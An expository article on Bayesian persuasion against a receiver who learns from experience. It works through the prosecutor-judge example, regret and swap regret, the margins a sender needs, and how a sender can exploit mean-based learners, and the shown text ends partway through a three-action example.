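# Persuading a Receiver Who Learns from Experience

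## What does the receiver learn, and what is the sender's gain measured against?

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of how a party that controls information can influence the decisions of a party that lacks it. The sender sees the state of the world, such as whether a defendant is guilty or a drug works. The receiver does not see it but must take an action that affects them both. The sender can influence her only by choosing what she finds out, not by paying her or changing what her actions are worth to her.

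*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the model its standard form, which assumes that the receiver knows a great deal. According to *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023), she must have an accurate belief about how likely each state is before any signal arrives (the prior), know the rule by which the sender turns states into signals, apply Bayes' rule without error, and know her own payoffs exactly. Experiments in behavioral economics suggest that people often don't meet these requirements. A newer line of work drops most of them and lets the receiver learn from experience. She faces the same kind of decision many times, sees how her actions turn out, and adjusts how she responds to each signal.

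The sender could do better with either receiver. A learner may hurt the sender by being slow to trust a signal that deserves trust, but may also help the sender by continuing to trust a signal after the sender has changed its meaning. Comparing the two receivers requires a benchmark for the sender's payoff and a measure of how well the receiver learns.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and both know this. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must by law report the full result. Formally,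 he chooses a *signaling scheme*, a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state.

Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty.

- If the prosecutor reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence. He earns 0.
- If he reveals everything, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants. He earns 0.3 per case.
- His best scheme sends "g" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, and "i" for the rest. That makes 60 defendants with the signal "g", 30 guilty and 30 innocent. The judge's belief in guilt on hearing "g" is exactly 0.5, so she convicts all 60. He earns 0.6 per case.

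The judge knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She still convicts 60, and she is right to, given what she has heard. At a belief of 0.5 she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she then does what the sender prefers. The result barely depends on this assumption. If the prosecutor sent "g" for 29 innocent defendants instead of 30, she would strictly prefer to convict and he would still earn 0.59.

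The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's best scheme. It gives her 70 correct verdicts in 100, from 30 convictions and 40 acquittals, and she would get the same number by acquitting everyone. Full disclosure would give her 100.

Why can the prosecutor not do better than 0.6? Bayes' rule forces the judge's beliefs, averaged over the signals she might hear, to equal the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition *Bayes plausibility*. In the example it reads

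$$0.3 = 0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5,$$

since she hears "i" 40% of the time and is then certain of innocence, and hears "g" 60% of the time and is then at 0.5. Any signal that leads to conviction must leave her at 0.5 or above. If such signals arrive with total probability $q$, they contribute at least $0.5q$ to an average of 0.3, so $q$ is at most 0.6. Bayes plausibility is also the only constraint, because for every set of beliefs that averages to the prior some signaling scheme produces it.

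### The persuasion value and commitment

The general version needs some notation. Write $\mu_0(\omega)$ for the prior probability of state $\omega$, $\pi(s\mid\omega)$ for the probability that the scheme sends signal $s$ in that state, and $u(\omega,a)$ and $v(\omega,a)$ for what the sender and the receiver get when she takes action $a$. On hearing $s$ the informed receiver computes her belief

$$\mu_s(\omega) = \frac{\mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(s\mid\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}\mu_0(\omega')\,\pi(s\mid\omega')}$$

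and takes an action $a_s$ that maximizes her expected payoff under it, with ties going to the sender. The *persuasion value* is the most the sender can earn per round in this way:

$$U^* = \max_\pi \sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\sum_s \pi(s\mid\omega)\,u(\omega,a_s).$$

For the prosecutor, $U^*=0.6$. Kamenica and Gentzkow show how to find this value from a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt. The payoff is 0 when the belief is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The lowest concave curve that never dips below this graph rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. $U^*$ is the curve's height at the prior of 0.3, which is 0.6.

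This value depends on what the judge knows. If she wrongly put the prior at 0.25, she would compute a belief of about 0.44 on hearing "g" and acquit everyone, so the prosecutor's best scheme would gain him nothing. The same happens if she has the prior right but thinks he sends "g" for half of the innocent defendants, because her belief after "g" is then about 0.46.

It also depends on *commitment*, the sender's ability to bind itself to a scheme that the receiver knows. Without commitment, the prosecutor would want to say "g" about every defendant, innocent or guilty. If he did, the judge would learn nothing from "g", stay at 0.3, and acquit. Economists call communication without commitment *cheap talk*. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) found that a sender who, like the prosecutor, wants the same thing in every state can earn at most the height of the quasiconcave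 envelope of the payoff graph. Roughly, this envelope fills in dips but does not build ramps up to a step. The prosecutor's graph has a step and no dip, so the envelope is still 0 at a belief of 0.3, and commitment is worth the whole 0.6 to him. But according to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), when the receiver has two actions and there are many states, commitment is worth nothing for about a quarter of all possible preferences.

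Kamenica and Gentzkow use examples to argue that commitment is realistic. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favors the accused. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy and stick to it, and anyone who wants to publish a clinical trial in a major medical journal has to register its design before enrolling patients. They also prove that no other communication game between the same two parties gives the sender a larger gain than commitment does. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) derives the same upper bound for the equilibria of its own model, and shows that the sender can reach it if the receiver has a suitable action for punishing the sender.

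These upper bounds apply in equilibrium, where the receiver's beliefs about the sender's behavior are correct. A receiver who learns from experience either has no such beliefs or has beliefs that lag behind the sender's behavior. $U^*$ is therefore a natural benchmark for what the sender earns from her, but the sender may be able to exceed it.

### The repeated game

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) sets out the repeated version. The paper is later and more general than *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, which Lin and Chen also wrote. The sender and the receiver play $T$ rounds, and each round goes as follows.

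1. The receiver fixes a response to every possible signal, going by the signals, actions and feedback of past rounds. The response can be random: on "g", convict with probability 0.8.
2. The sender picks a signaling scheme for this round. It has promised nothing, and the receiver does not see the scheme.
3. Nature draws the state from the prior. The sender sees the state and sends a signal according to the scheme.
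4. The receiver takes the action that her response prescribes for that signal.
5. Both collect their payoffs, and the receiver gets some feedback from which to learn.

The sender's result is its average payoff over the $T$ rounds, which one then compares with $U^*$.

The receiver learns only which action works best for her after each signal. She doesn't have to form a belief about the state, estimate the prior or work out the scheme. In other models of an underinformed receiver, the receiver has to do more. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), for example, the sender does commit, and the receiver estimates the scheme from data and then responds rationally to her estimate.

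She does need feedback, though, which is a demanding assumption for a real judge, since someone would have to tell her afterwards whether the verdict was just. Lin and Chen do not require a particular kind. With *full-information feedback*, the receiver learns after each round what utility every action would have given her. With *bandit feedback*, she learns only the utility of the action she took. The two are equivalent in the courtroom, because a judge who learns that her acquittal was unjust can infer that a conviction would have been just. They differ if she also has an action, such as declining to rule, that gives her the same utility in every state, because under bandit feedback she learns nothing from taking it.

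In the standard model, the sender moves first and the receiver reacts to the scheme. Lin and Chen reverse this order within each round. A learner's response depends on her past experience, so it is already set when the sender chooses, and a sender who knows her learning rule can work it out. Suppose the judge has come to convict on "g". The prosecutor can send "g" for every defendant in this round and win for certain, whereas he would win with probability 0.6 against an informed judge. But only 30% of these defendants are guilty, and as the judge learns from this, at some point she stops convicting on "g". Whether the early gains can outweigh the later losses depends on how she learns. This order favors the sender, which is useful for proving limits because a limit that holds for a sender who can anticipate the receiver's response also holds for one who can't.

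The order of moves also removes the difference between persuasion and cheap talk. In the one-shot game, a committed sender can show the receiver its scheme, and she can react to it. A learner never sees the scheme and interprets signals from past experience. She has fixed her response before the sender chooses, so it makes no difference to her whether the sender committed to a rule before seeing the state or chose what to say afterwards. Lin and Chen therefore treat "persuasion with a learning receiver" and "cheap talk with a learning receiver" as two names for one model. This leaves a wide range of possibilities for the prosecutor, since the informed judge gives him 0.6 under persuasion and 0 under cheap talk.

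### Regret and swap regret

To say anything general about learners one needs a standard of competence that does not depend on the details of their algorithms. The usual standard is *regret*: how much more the receiver would have earned with the best fixed action for each signal, judged in hindsight. Let $s^t$, $\omega^t$ and $a^t$ be the signal, state and action in round $t$, and let $d$ be a rule that assigns one action to each signal. Then

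$$\text{Regret} = \max_{d:\,S\to A}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(v(\omega^t, d(s^t)) - v(\omega^t, a^t)\big)\right].$$

*Swap regret* allows more alternatives. The rule $d$ may now look at the action the receiver actually took as well as at the signal:

$$\text{Swap regret} = \max_{d:\,S\times A\to A}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(v(\omega^t, d(s^t,a^t)) - v(\omega^t, a^t)\big)\right].$$

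Blum and Mansour's *From External to Internal Regret* gives an investor's version of such an alternative: "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead." An investor has low regret if holding any one stock throughout would not have earned her much more. To have low swap regret, she must also not have been able to earn much more through replacements like Microsoft for IBM. A rule that ignores the receiver's own action is a special case of a rule that can depend on it, so swap regret is never smaller than regret.

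A receiver is a *no-regret learner* if her regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the sender does, including changing the scheme every round to increase her regret. She is a *no-swap-regret learner* if the same holds for her swap regret.

A short example shows how much the two measures can differ. The receiver hears the same signal in eight rounds. The state is A in the first four rounds and B in the last four. Action X gives her +1 in state A and −1 in state B, action Y gives the reverse, and abstaining gives 0. She plays X in the first four rounds and abstains in the last four.

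| On this signal | Rounds 1–4 (state A) | Rounds 5–8 (state B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she did: X, then abstain | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Always X | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Always Y | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep X, but replace abstaining with Y | 4 | 4 | 8 |

She earned 4 and each fixed action would have earned 0, so her regret is −4. But the state was B whenever she abstained, and playing Y in those rounds would have brought her total to 8, so her swap regret is 4. If the same pattern continues over $T$ rounds, her regret is $-T/2$ and her swap regret is $T/2$, so her swap regret stays at half a point per round however long the game lasts.

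The signal was the same throughout, so a rule based only on the signal cannot separate the early rounds from the late ones, though the receiver's own action could have. Her action carried information about the state that she did not use, and a sender who knows her habits may be able to use it instead. Many natural learners have this weakness. Mean-based learners, who almost never take an action whose past total payoff on a signal is clearly below another's, can have vanishing regret but still have large swap regret.

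The example needs its third action. With only two actions, X and Y, switching to "always Y" changes only the rounds where the receiver played X, so it is the same as replacing X with Y. On a single signal, her swap regret is therefore at most twice her regret (or zero, if her regret is negative). This means a judge can do well on a signal by one measure and badly by the other only if she can decline to rule as well as convict or acquit.

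### Building such learners

Both kinds of learner exist, and the constructions are simple. Blum and Mansour's textbook chapter, *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, first explains why the standard is no higher. No algorithm can keep up with the best *sequence* of actions in hindsight, because an opponent can always make the algorithm's least likely action the good one. A learner can keep up with the best fixed action, but only if she randomizes. If her next action is predictable, an opponent can make only that action fail. With $N$ actions, she then loses in all $T$ rounds, while some fixed action would have lost in at most $T/N$ of them.

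Randomized Weighted Majority is one method that works. Every action starts with a weight of 1. Whenever an action would have lost, the learner multiplies its weight by a number slightly below 1, and she picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. With full-information feedback and losses between 0 and 1, a well-chosen multiplier keeps regret below $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. With two actions, this bound is about 17 after 100 rounds, or 0.17 per round, and about 167 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.017 per round.

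Lin and Chen call no-regret learning a mild requirement and name several common algorithms that satisfy it, including UCB, which always picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate of its payoff. But UCB is deterministic, so its guarantee can fail if the sender switches schemes. The guarantee holds if the sender keeps to one scheme, because the payoffs on each signal then come from a fixed distribution.

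For swap regret, Blum and Mansour run $N$ no-regret learners side by side, one for each action. The learner for action $i$ learns what to do instead of $i$, and takes a share of each round's loss equal to the probability that the combined learner put on $i$. The combined learner chooses its probabilities so that drawing an action directly gives the same distribution as drawing one of the $N$ learners with those probabilities and letting it choose the action. The losses of the $N$ learners then add up to the combined learner's loss, and its swap regret is at most the sum of their regrets. With full information, this bound is of order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$, and Ito (2020) proved that no algorithm can improve on that order. The number of rounds a receiver needs to get her swap regret down to a given level therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of her actions, while for ordinary regret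 it grows only with the logarithm of that number. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) avoids this growth for very large action sets, with a swap-regret bound that does not depend on the number of actions, provided that the learner is scored on the probabilities she assigns and not on the single action she draws.

None of these algorithms knows about signals. Lin and Chen add them in the most direct way: the receiver runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each signal. When signal $s$ arrives she consults copy $s$, takes the action it recommends, and passes the feedback to that copy alone. If signal $s$ comes up $T_s$ times, her total regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets over $T_s$ rounds each. The best bandit algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{|A|T_s}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The sum is largest when all $|S|$ signals are equally common, which gives

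$$\text{Regret} = O\big(\sqrt{|A||S|T}\big), \qquad \text{Swap regret} = O\big(|A|\sqrt{|S|T}\big),$$

where the swap-regret rate comes from running no-swap-regret copies in the same way. Divided by $T$, both go to zero.

The receiver learns slowly under this construction because the copies share nothing, so what she learns about one signal never helps her with another. With twice as many signals, she needs twice as many rounds to reach the same regret per round. Learning is slowest for rare signals. If a signal turns up once in a hundred rounds, its copy has had only 100 rounds to learn from after 10,000 rounds. Even with full-information feedback, the Weighted Majority bound then guarantees only that the receiver loses no more than 0.17 per round in which she hears that signal.

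## Can the sender earn as much from a learner as from a receiver who knows the scheme?

While a receiver is still learning what a signal means, she may ignore it, and the sender then earns less than a receiver who knew the scheme would give it. Lin and Chen prove that this shortfall fades as the rounds accumulate. If the receiver's total regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\text{Reg}(T)$, the sender can earn an average of at least

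$$U^* - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\text{Reg}(T)}{T}}\right)$$

per round. To do so it picks one signaling scheme and uses it in every round. It has to know the prior, both parties' payoffs and the bound $\text{Reg}(T)$, but it doesn't need to know which algorithm the receiver runs.

Against a learner, the sender should usually pick a scheme slightly different from the one that is best against an informed receiver. The prosecutor's best scheme against the informed judge may earn him nothing from a learner, so he has to give up part of his 0.6 payoff to be sure of the rest.

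### From regret to approximate best response

Lin and Chen's proof reduces the game of $T$ rounds to a game of one round. Suppose the prosecutor uses the same scheme throughout. The judge then faces the same problem every time, so her expected payoff depends only on how often she takes each action after each signal. If she hears "g" 10,000 times, acquits the first 1,000 times and convicts from then on, her expected payoff and the prosecutor's are the same as if she had acquitted at random 10% of the time.

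This means one can replace the learner by her average strategy $\rho$, where $\rho(a\mid s)$ is the probability that she takes action $a$ on hearing $s$, averaged over the rounds. Write $U(\pi,\rho)$ and $V(\pi,\rho)$ for what the sender and the receiver expect to earn in a single round under scheme $\pi$ and strategy $\rho$. The sender's average payoff over the whole game is $U(\pi,\rho)$, and the receiver's regret per round is

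$$\max_{d} V(\pi,d) - V(\pi,\rho).$$

If this is at most $\delta$, then $\rho$ is a *δ-approximate best response*, a strategy whose expected payoff is within $\delta$ of the best possible. The sender can therefore treat the learner as someone who knows the scheme but may use any δ-approximate best response, with $\delta = \text{Reg}(T)/T$. The sender should pick the scheme that earns it the most when she chooses the response of this kind that is worst for the sender.

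The argument holds only if the scheme stays fixed. If the prosecutor changed the meaning of "g" halfway through, the timing of the judge's acquittals would matter.

### Leaving the judge a margin

Under the prosecutor's classic scheme, 60 of every 100 defendants get the signal "g" and 30 of those are guilty, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting them. She can therefore acquit everyone with no regret, and the prosecutor earns 0. The standard model assumes that she breaks such ties in his favor, but the definition of a no-regret learner doesn't require it.

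The prosecutor can fix this by sending "g" for fewer innocent defendants. If he sends it for 20 of them, 50 defendants get "g". The judge would get 30 verdicts right by convicting all 50 and 20 right by acquitting them all, so convicting gives her 10 more correct verdicts per 100 cases, or 0.1 per round.

Call this cost $m$, the judge's margin. For a margin of $m$, the prosecutor sends "g" in a share $0.6-m$ of all cases. If the judge acquits on a fraction $x$ of those signals, her regret is $xm$ per round. Her regret is at most $\delta$, so $x$ is at most $\delta/m$, and the prosecutor earns at least

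$$(0.6-m)\left(1-\frac{\delta}{m}\right).$$

With a larger margin he sends "g" less often, but the judge acts on it more reliably. The best compromise is $m=\sqrt{0.6\,\delta}$, which guarantees him

$$0.6 - 2\sqrt{0.6\,\delta} + \delta.$$

For $\delta=0.01$ the margin is about 0.077. The prosecutor sends "g" for the 30 guilty defendants and about 22 innocent ones, the judge may acquit up to 13% of them, and he earns at least 0.455 per case. For $\delta=0.001$ he earns at least 0.552. (The formula applies up to $\delta=0.15$. Beyond that, he does best to disclose everything, which guarantees him $0.3-\delta$.)

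The sender sets the margin using his estimate of $\delta$, and overestimating is safer than underestimating. If he prepares for 0.01 and $\delta$ is actually 0.001, his guarantee is 0.516 instead of 0.552. If he prepares for 0.001 and $\delta$ is actually 0.01, his guarantee is 0.341 instead of 0.455.

Lin and Chen show that no scheme guarantees him more than the formula above, even if he uses more signals, say one for strong evidence and one for weak. The worst judge for him would use up her permitted regret on the weak signal first, because wrongly acquitting there adds the least to her regret.

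### Why the loss is a square root

The sender's loss is of order $\sqrt\delta$, which is much larger than $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. A regret of $\delta$ limits only what the receiver loses on average, so she can still make fairly bad choices now and then. For example, she can take an action that is $\sqrt\delta$ worse than the best one with probability $\sqrt\delta$. She then loses $\sqrt\delta\times\sqrt\delta=\delta$ on average, but the sender can lose a full point each time she does this, or about $\sqrt\delta$ on average.

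The sender would lose much less if the receiver's mistakes were deterministic, meaning that she always takes the same action after a given signal and that action is never more than $\delta$ worse than the best one. With $\delta=0.01$, the prosecutor would only have to raise the judge's belief in guilt after "g" slightly above 0.505. She would then have to convict every time, and he would earn about 0.594, a loss of 0.006, compared with 0.145 when her mistakes can be random. In general, Lin and Chen find that the loss is of order $\delta$ for deterministic mistakes and $\sqrt\delta$ for random ones.

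Learners fall under the randomized case because a no-regret learner has to randomize. Also, if she takes one action on every "g" for a while and then switches to the other, her average strategy is a mixture of the two.

Typical learning algorithms have total regret of order $\sqrt T$, so their regret per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. The prosecutor's guaranteed loss shrinks as the square root of that, $T^{-1/4}$, so he needs 16 times as many rounds to halve it. The table applies the margin formula to a judge who runs one copy of Randomized Weighted Majority for each of the two signals, which keeps her total regret below $2\sqrt{2T\ln 2}$.

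| Rounds | Bound on regret per round | Defendants given "g", per 100 | Prosecutor's guarantee per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.235 | 30 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.074 | 39 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 48 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0024 | 56 | 0.53 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00024 | 59 | 0.58 |

These numbers look bad for the prosecutor, and he can't improve on the rate if he knows only the regret bound. Lin and Chen prove that for any sender strategy, including one that adapts to the receiver's behavior, some no-regret learner limits the sender to at most the guarantee for half the permitted regret. The same is true of no-swap-regret learners. But they build this learner specifically to counter that strategy. The learner knows the strategy in advance, plays the approximate best response that hurts the sender most in every round, and switches to an ordinary algorithm if the sender departs from the strategy.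 It is hard to see why a real receiver would behave like this.

Ordinary learners are much better for the prosecutor. One example is a judge who convicts on "g" whenever most defendants with that signal have so far turned out guilty, and tosses a coin when the record is tied. Against the scheme with a margin of 0.077, she will wrongly acquit on only about 23 "g" signals on average, however long the game lasts. A regret of 0.01 per round would allow about 675 such acquittals in 10,000 rounds. She is too predictable to be a no-regret learner, but many no-regret algorithms also choose, with high probability, whatever has done best so far.

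Chen and Lin prove that, for this whole class of learners, the sender can get as close to $U^*$ as it likes in the long run. When the scheme is fixed, the frequencies in the receiver's record settle near the true ones, and with a margin in place she ends up taking the recommended action almost every time.

### Other receivers who nearly best respond

The margin also protects the sender against receivers who know the scheme but respond to it imperfectly. One model of such a receiver is *quantal response*, in which she picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda\times\text{expected payoff})$. Better actions are more likely, and the larger $\lambda$ is, the fewer mistakes she makes. Lin and Chen show that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this is a δ-approximate best response with

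$$\delta=\frac{1+\log(|A|\lambda)}{\lambda},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions.

For a judge with $\lambda=100$, this gives $\delta\approx0.063$ and guarantees the prosecutor only 0.27, but he can do much better. Under the classic scheme she is indifferent on "g" and convicts half the time, which earns him 0.3. If he raises her belief on "g" to 0.525, she convicts more than 99% of the time and he earns about 0.57. Her mistakes become rare once they lower her payoff even slightly, whereas the worst-case judge makes as many as the guarantee allows.

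A receiver with slightly wrong beliefs is easier for the sender to handle because her mistakes are deterministic. If her belief after each signal is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one (in total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any event), her action is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best, so the sender's loss is of order $\varepsilon$. For example, the judge who wrongly puts the prior at 0.25 acquits everyone under the classic scheme, but she is willing to convict if the prosecutor sends "g" for one in three innocent defendants instead of three in seven, and he then earns 0.533.

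If the receiver's error follows a simple pattern, the sender can also learn it. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a receiver whose belief after a signal is a weighted average of the prior and the correct posterior. The weight is fixed, but the sender doesn't know it and sees only the receiver's actions. For example, a judge who put a weight of 0.2 on the prior would convict on "g" only if the correct posterior probability of guilt was at least 0.55, so the most the prosecutor could earn is 0.545. Pan and colleagues give the sender a method for finding the weight while continuing to persuade. The sender's total loss over $T$ rounds, compared with a sender who knew the weight from the start, grows only as $\log\log T$, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate.

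Against the worst no-regret learner, by contrast, the sender's total shortfall from $U^*$ can grow as $T^{3/4}$. The benchmarks differ, since a sender who knows the receiver's bias may still earn less than $U^*$. But the biased receiver is easier to deal with because a single number describes her, while a regret bound does not determine which mistakes the learner will make or when.

### When the sender cannot create a margin

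The guarantee requires that the sender can make the receiver strictly prefer each action the sender might want her to take. Chen and Lin give an example with two equally likely states where the sender can't do this. The sender earns 1 if the receiver takes action $a_1$ in state 1, and 0 otherwise. The receiver earns 1 if she takes action $a_2$ in state 2, and 0 otherwise.

In the standard model, the sender reveals the state. In state 1 the receiver earns 0 whatever she does, and by assumption she then takes $a_1$, so the sender earns 1/2 on average. But a learner can take $a_2$ every time without lowering her payoff. Her regret is then zero under every scheme, and the sender earns 0. The sender can't create a margin in favor of $a_1$ because no belief makes her strictly prefer it.

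Lin and Chen rule this out by assuming that the receiver has no *weakly dominated* action, which is an action that another action, or a random mixture of other actions, matches or beats in every state. Chen and Lin's earlier condition was stricter, requiring each action to be the unique best one in some state. The difference matters for a judge who can decline to rule. If declining always gives her a utility of 0.7, it is her best action when she is unsure but never when she knows the truth, so only the later condition allows this case. If declining gives her 0.5 or less, both conditions exclude the case, because she could do at least as well by tossing a coin between conviction and acquittal.

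The second condition is that every state has positive probability under the prior, and the size of the guarantee depends on how likely the rarest one is. Let $p_0$ be its probability, and let $B$ be a bound on the size of the sender's payoff. Let $G$ be a margin that the sender could create for any action if it could give the receiver any belief it liked: for each action there is a belief at which that action beats all others by at least $G$. For a receiver with total regret of at most $\text{Reg}(T)$, Lin and Chen's guarantee is

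$$U^* - 4B\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{2}{p_0}\right)\frac{1}{G}}\;\sqrt{\frac{\text{Reg}(T)}{T}},$$

provided that $T$ is large enough for the regret per round to be below $Gp_0/2$.

In the courtroom, $B=1$, $G=1$ and $p_0=0.3$, so this formula gives a loss of about $11\sqrt\delta$, compared with about $1.5\sqrt\delta$ from the direct calculation. The formula's figure is larger because it has to cover every game that meets the conditions. It guarantees the prosecutor nothing unless $\delta$ is below about 0.003. The formula is more useful for showing what the loss depends on than for estimating the loss in a particular case.

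Chen and Lin's general method for creating a margin shows why rare states matter. They start from the scheme that is best against an informed receiver, but with a small probability $\alpha$ the sender instead recommends the action that is best for the receiver in the true state. With $\alpha=1/3$, the prosecutor sends "g" for 20 innocent defendants instead of 30. The sender loses at most $\alpha$ per round. But if an action is best for the receiver only in a rare state, the sender seldom recommends it honestly, so a small $\alpha$ hardly increases its appeal.

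Lin and Chen use a similar idea under their weaker condition. They shift the belief after each signal slightly toward one at which the receiver clearly prefers the recommended action. Bayes plausibility requires the beliefs to average to the prior, and the shifted beliefs may not, so the sender adds an extra signal to restore the average. When some state is very unlikely under the prior, the sender may have to use the extra signal more often, which reduces its payoff further.

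The effect appears if we add a third state, with a small probability $p$, to Chen and Lin's two-state example. In this state the receiver earns 1 from $a_1$ and 0 from $a_2$, and the sender earns nothing. No action is weakly dominated any more. The sender can now recommend $a_1$ in both state 1 and the new state, and ignoring the recommendation would lower the receiver's payoff by $p$ per round. With regret of at most $\delta$, she can ignore it a fraction $\delta/p$ of the time, so the sender earns about $\tfrac12(1-\delta/p)$. If $p=0.01$, the sender earns about 0.45 when $\delta=0.001$ but 0 when $\delta=0.01$. The conditions hold in both cases, but in the second the receiver hasn't learned enough for the rare state to influence her.

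### Consistency in place of commitment

Without commitment, the prosecutor would earn 0 from an informed judge. A learner gives him nearly 0.6 in the long run. She goes by how past cases with "g" turned out, and if he keeps using the same scheme, those cases are an accurate guide to the next one. She doesn't need a reason to believe that he will stay consistent. (Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, can replace commitment in a similar way if the receiver checks for it.)

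With commitment, the prosecutor earns 0.6 from the first case, but without it, even a consistent prosecutor has to wait for the judge to learn. If there are few rounds, he may have no guarantee at all. For the Weighted Majority judge in the table, the bound on regret per round stays above 0.3 until about round 62. Until then, she could acquit everyone, even under full disclosure, without exceeding the bound.

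An impatient sender is in much the same position. Lin and Chen's guarantee applies to the unweighted average over all $T$ rounds, so late rounds count as much as early ones. If the prosecutor cares mainly about the next 100 cases, his guarantee is closer to the 0.06 in the first row of the table than to 0.6, however long the judge stays in office.

An impatient prosecutor also has more reason to abandon the scheme. Suppose the judge relies on her record of past cases, and the prosecutor has sent "g" 1,000 times with a margin of 0.077. Her record shows about 574 guilty defendants and 426 innocent ones, a lead of 148. If he now sends "g" for everyone, 70% of the new cases are innocent and the lead shrinks by 0.4 per case on average. She keeps convicting for about 370 cases, and he earns 1 per case instead of an average of 0.52. A prosecutor about to retire would do this, but one who plans to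 stay has to weigh the extra convictions against what he loses once she stops trusting "g", which depends on how she learns.

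## When can the sender earn more from a learner?

The retiring prosecutor's final run of convictions does not raise his average above 0.6 convictions per case. He needed about 1,913 cases to send the first 1,000 "g" signals. When the judge stops convicting, about 370 cases later, her record shows 685 guilty and 685 innocent defendants. By then he has won 1,370 convictions in 2,283 cases, or 0.6 per case. Abandoning the scheme only recovers the convictions he gave up earlier by keeping a margin.

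No other timing would help him. A judge who goes by her record convicts on a signal only while at least half of the defendants she has seen with that signal were guilty. Her convictions on it therefore never exceed twice the number of guilty defendants who had it. Since 30% of all defendants are guilty, he can't win more than 60% of his cases.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved a general version of this limit for repeated games without signals, in which an "optimizer" plays against a learner. The benchmark corresponding to $U^*$ is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the optimizer could earn by announcing a strategy and letting the learner best respond. If the learner has no regret and only two actions, the optimizer can't earn more than this value per round in the long run. The same limit holds for any number of actions if the learner loses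 whatever the optimizer gains. But in other games with three actions, the optimizer can earn much more.

### Learners who follow their totals

The learners it can exploit in this way are *mean-based*. Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg introduced the term in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2018). For a receiver of signals, let

$$\sigma_s^t(a)=\sum_{j\le t,\;s^j=s} v(\omega^j,a)$$

be what she would have earned in the first $t$ rounds by taking action $a$ every time she heard $s$. Her algorithm is *γ-mean-based* if she takes $a$ on signal $s$ in round $t$ with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever some other action $a'$ is ahead by more than $\gamma T$:

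$$\sigma_s^{t-1}(a) < \sigma_s^{t-1}(a')-\gamma T.$$

It is mean-based if this holds for a $\gamma$ that goes to zero as $T$ grows. When the totals differ by less than $\gamma T$, the definition does not restrict her choice.

Several standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

- *Multiplicative weights*, also known as Hedge, picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\eta\,\sigma_s(a))$, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. Randomized Weighted Majority is a version of it.
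- *Follow the perturbed leader* adds random noise to each total and takes the action that comes out highest.
- *EXP3* is multiplicative weights for bandit feedback. It estimates the totals by dividing each payoff it sees by the probability with which it chose that action.

Suppose the judge uses Hedge with $\eta=0.01$ and conviction leads acquittal by 148 points, as it does just before the prosecutor's final run. She then convicts on "g" with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.48})\approx0.815$. If the next defendant is guilty, the lead becomes 149 and the probability rises to 0.816. It reaches 0.99 when the lead is about 460. Each case changes the probability only a little, and the oldest case counts as much as the latest. In a game of 10,000 rounds, this judge is γ-mean-based with $\gamma\approx0.034$, because she takes an action that is 340 points behind at most 3.4% of the time. With a million rounds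 and $\eta=0.001$, $\gamma$ is about 0.005.

### Building a reputation and then using it up

A sender can exploit a receiver who gives old and new cases equal weight. For a long time, the sender sends a signal in only one state. The receiver's totals for that signal come to favor the action that suits this state and weigh heavily against the action that suits the other. Then the sender starts using the signal in the other state. The receiver's best action changes, but its total is far behind, so she avoids it until the new cases make up for the old ones. The sender gains if it likes what she does in the meantime.

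Lin and Chen show this in a persuasion problem with two equally likely states, A and B, and three actions, L, M and R.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's payoff in state A | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Sender's payoff in state B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Receiver's payoff in state A | ε | −1 | 0 |
| Receiver's payoff in state B | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, which Lin and Chen set to $\sqrt\gamma$. The table differs from theirs in one entry. The published version gives the sender −2 for M in state A, but the proof uses 0, and the strategy in the proof fails with −2.

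The sender wants the receiver to take R in state B, but an informed receiver won't do this often enough for the sender to gain. If she thinks B is more likely than A, she takes M, and the sender gets 0. If she thinks A is at least as likely as B, R gives the sender at most 0 on average, and L gives it 0. So $U^*=0$.

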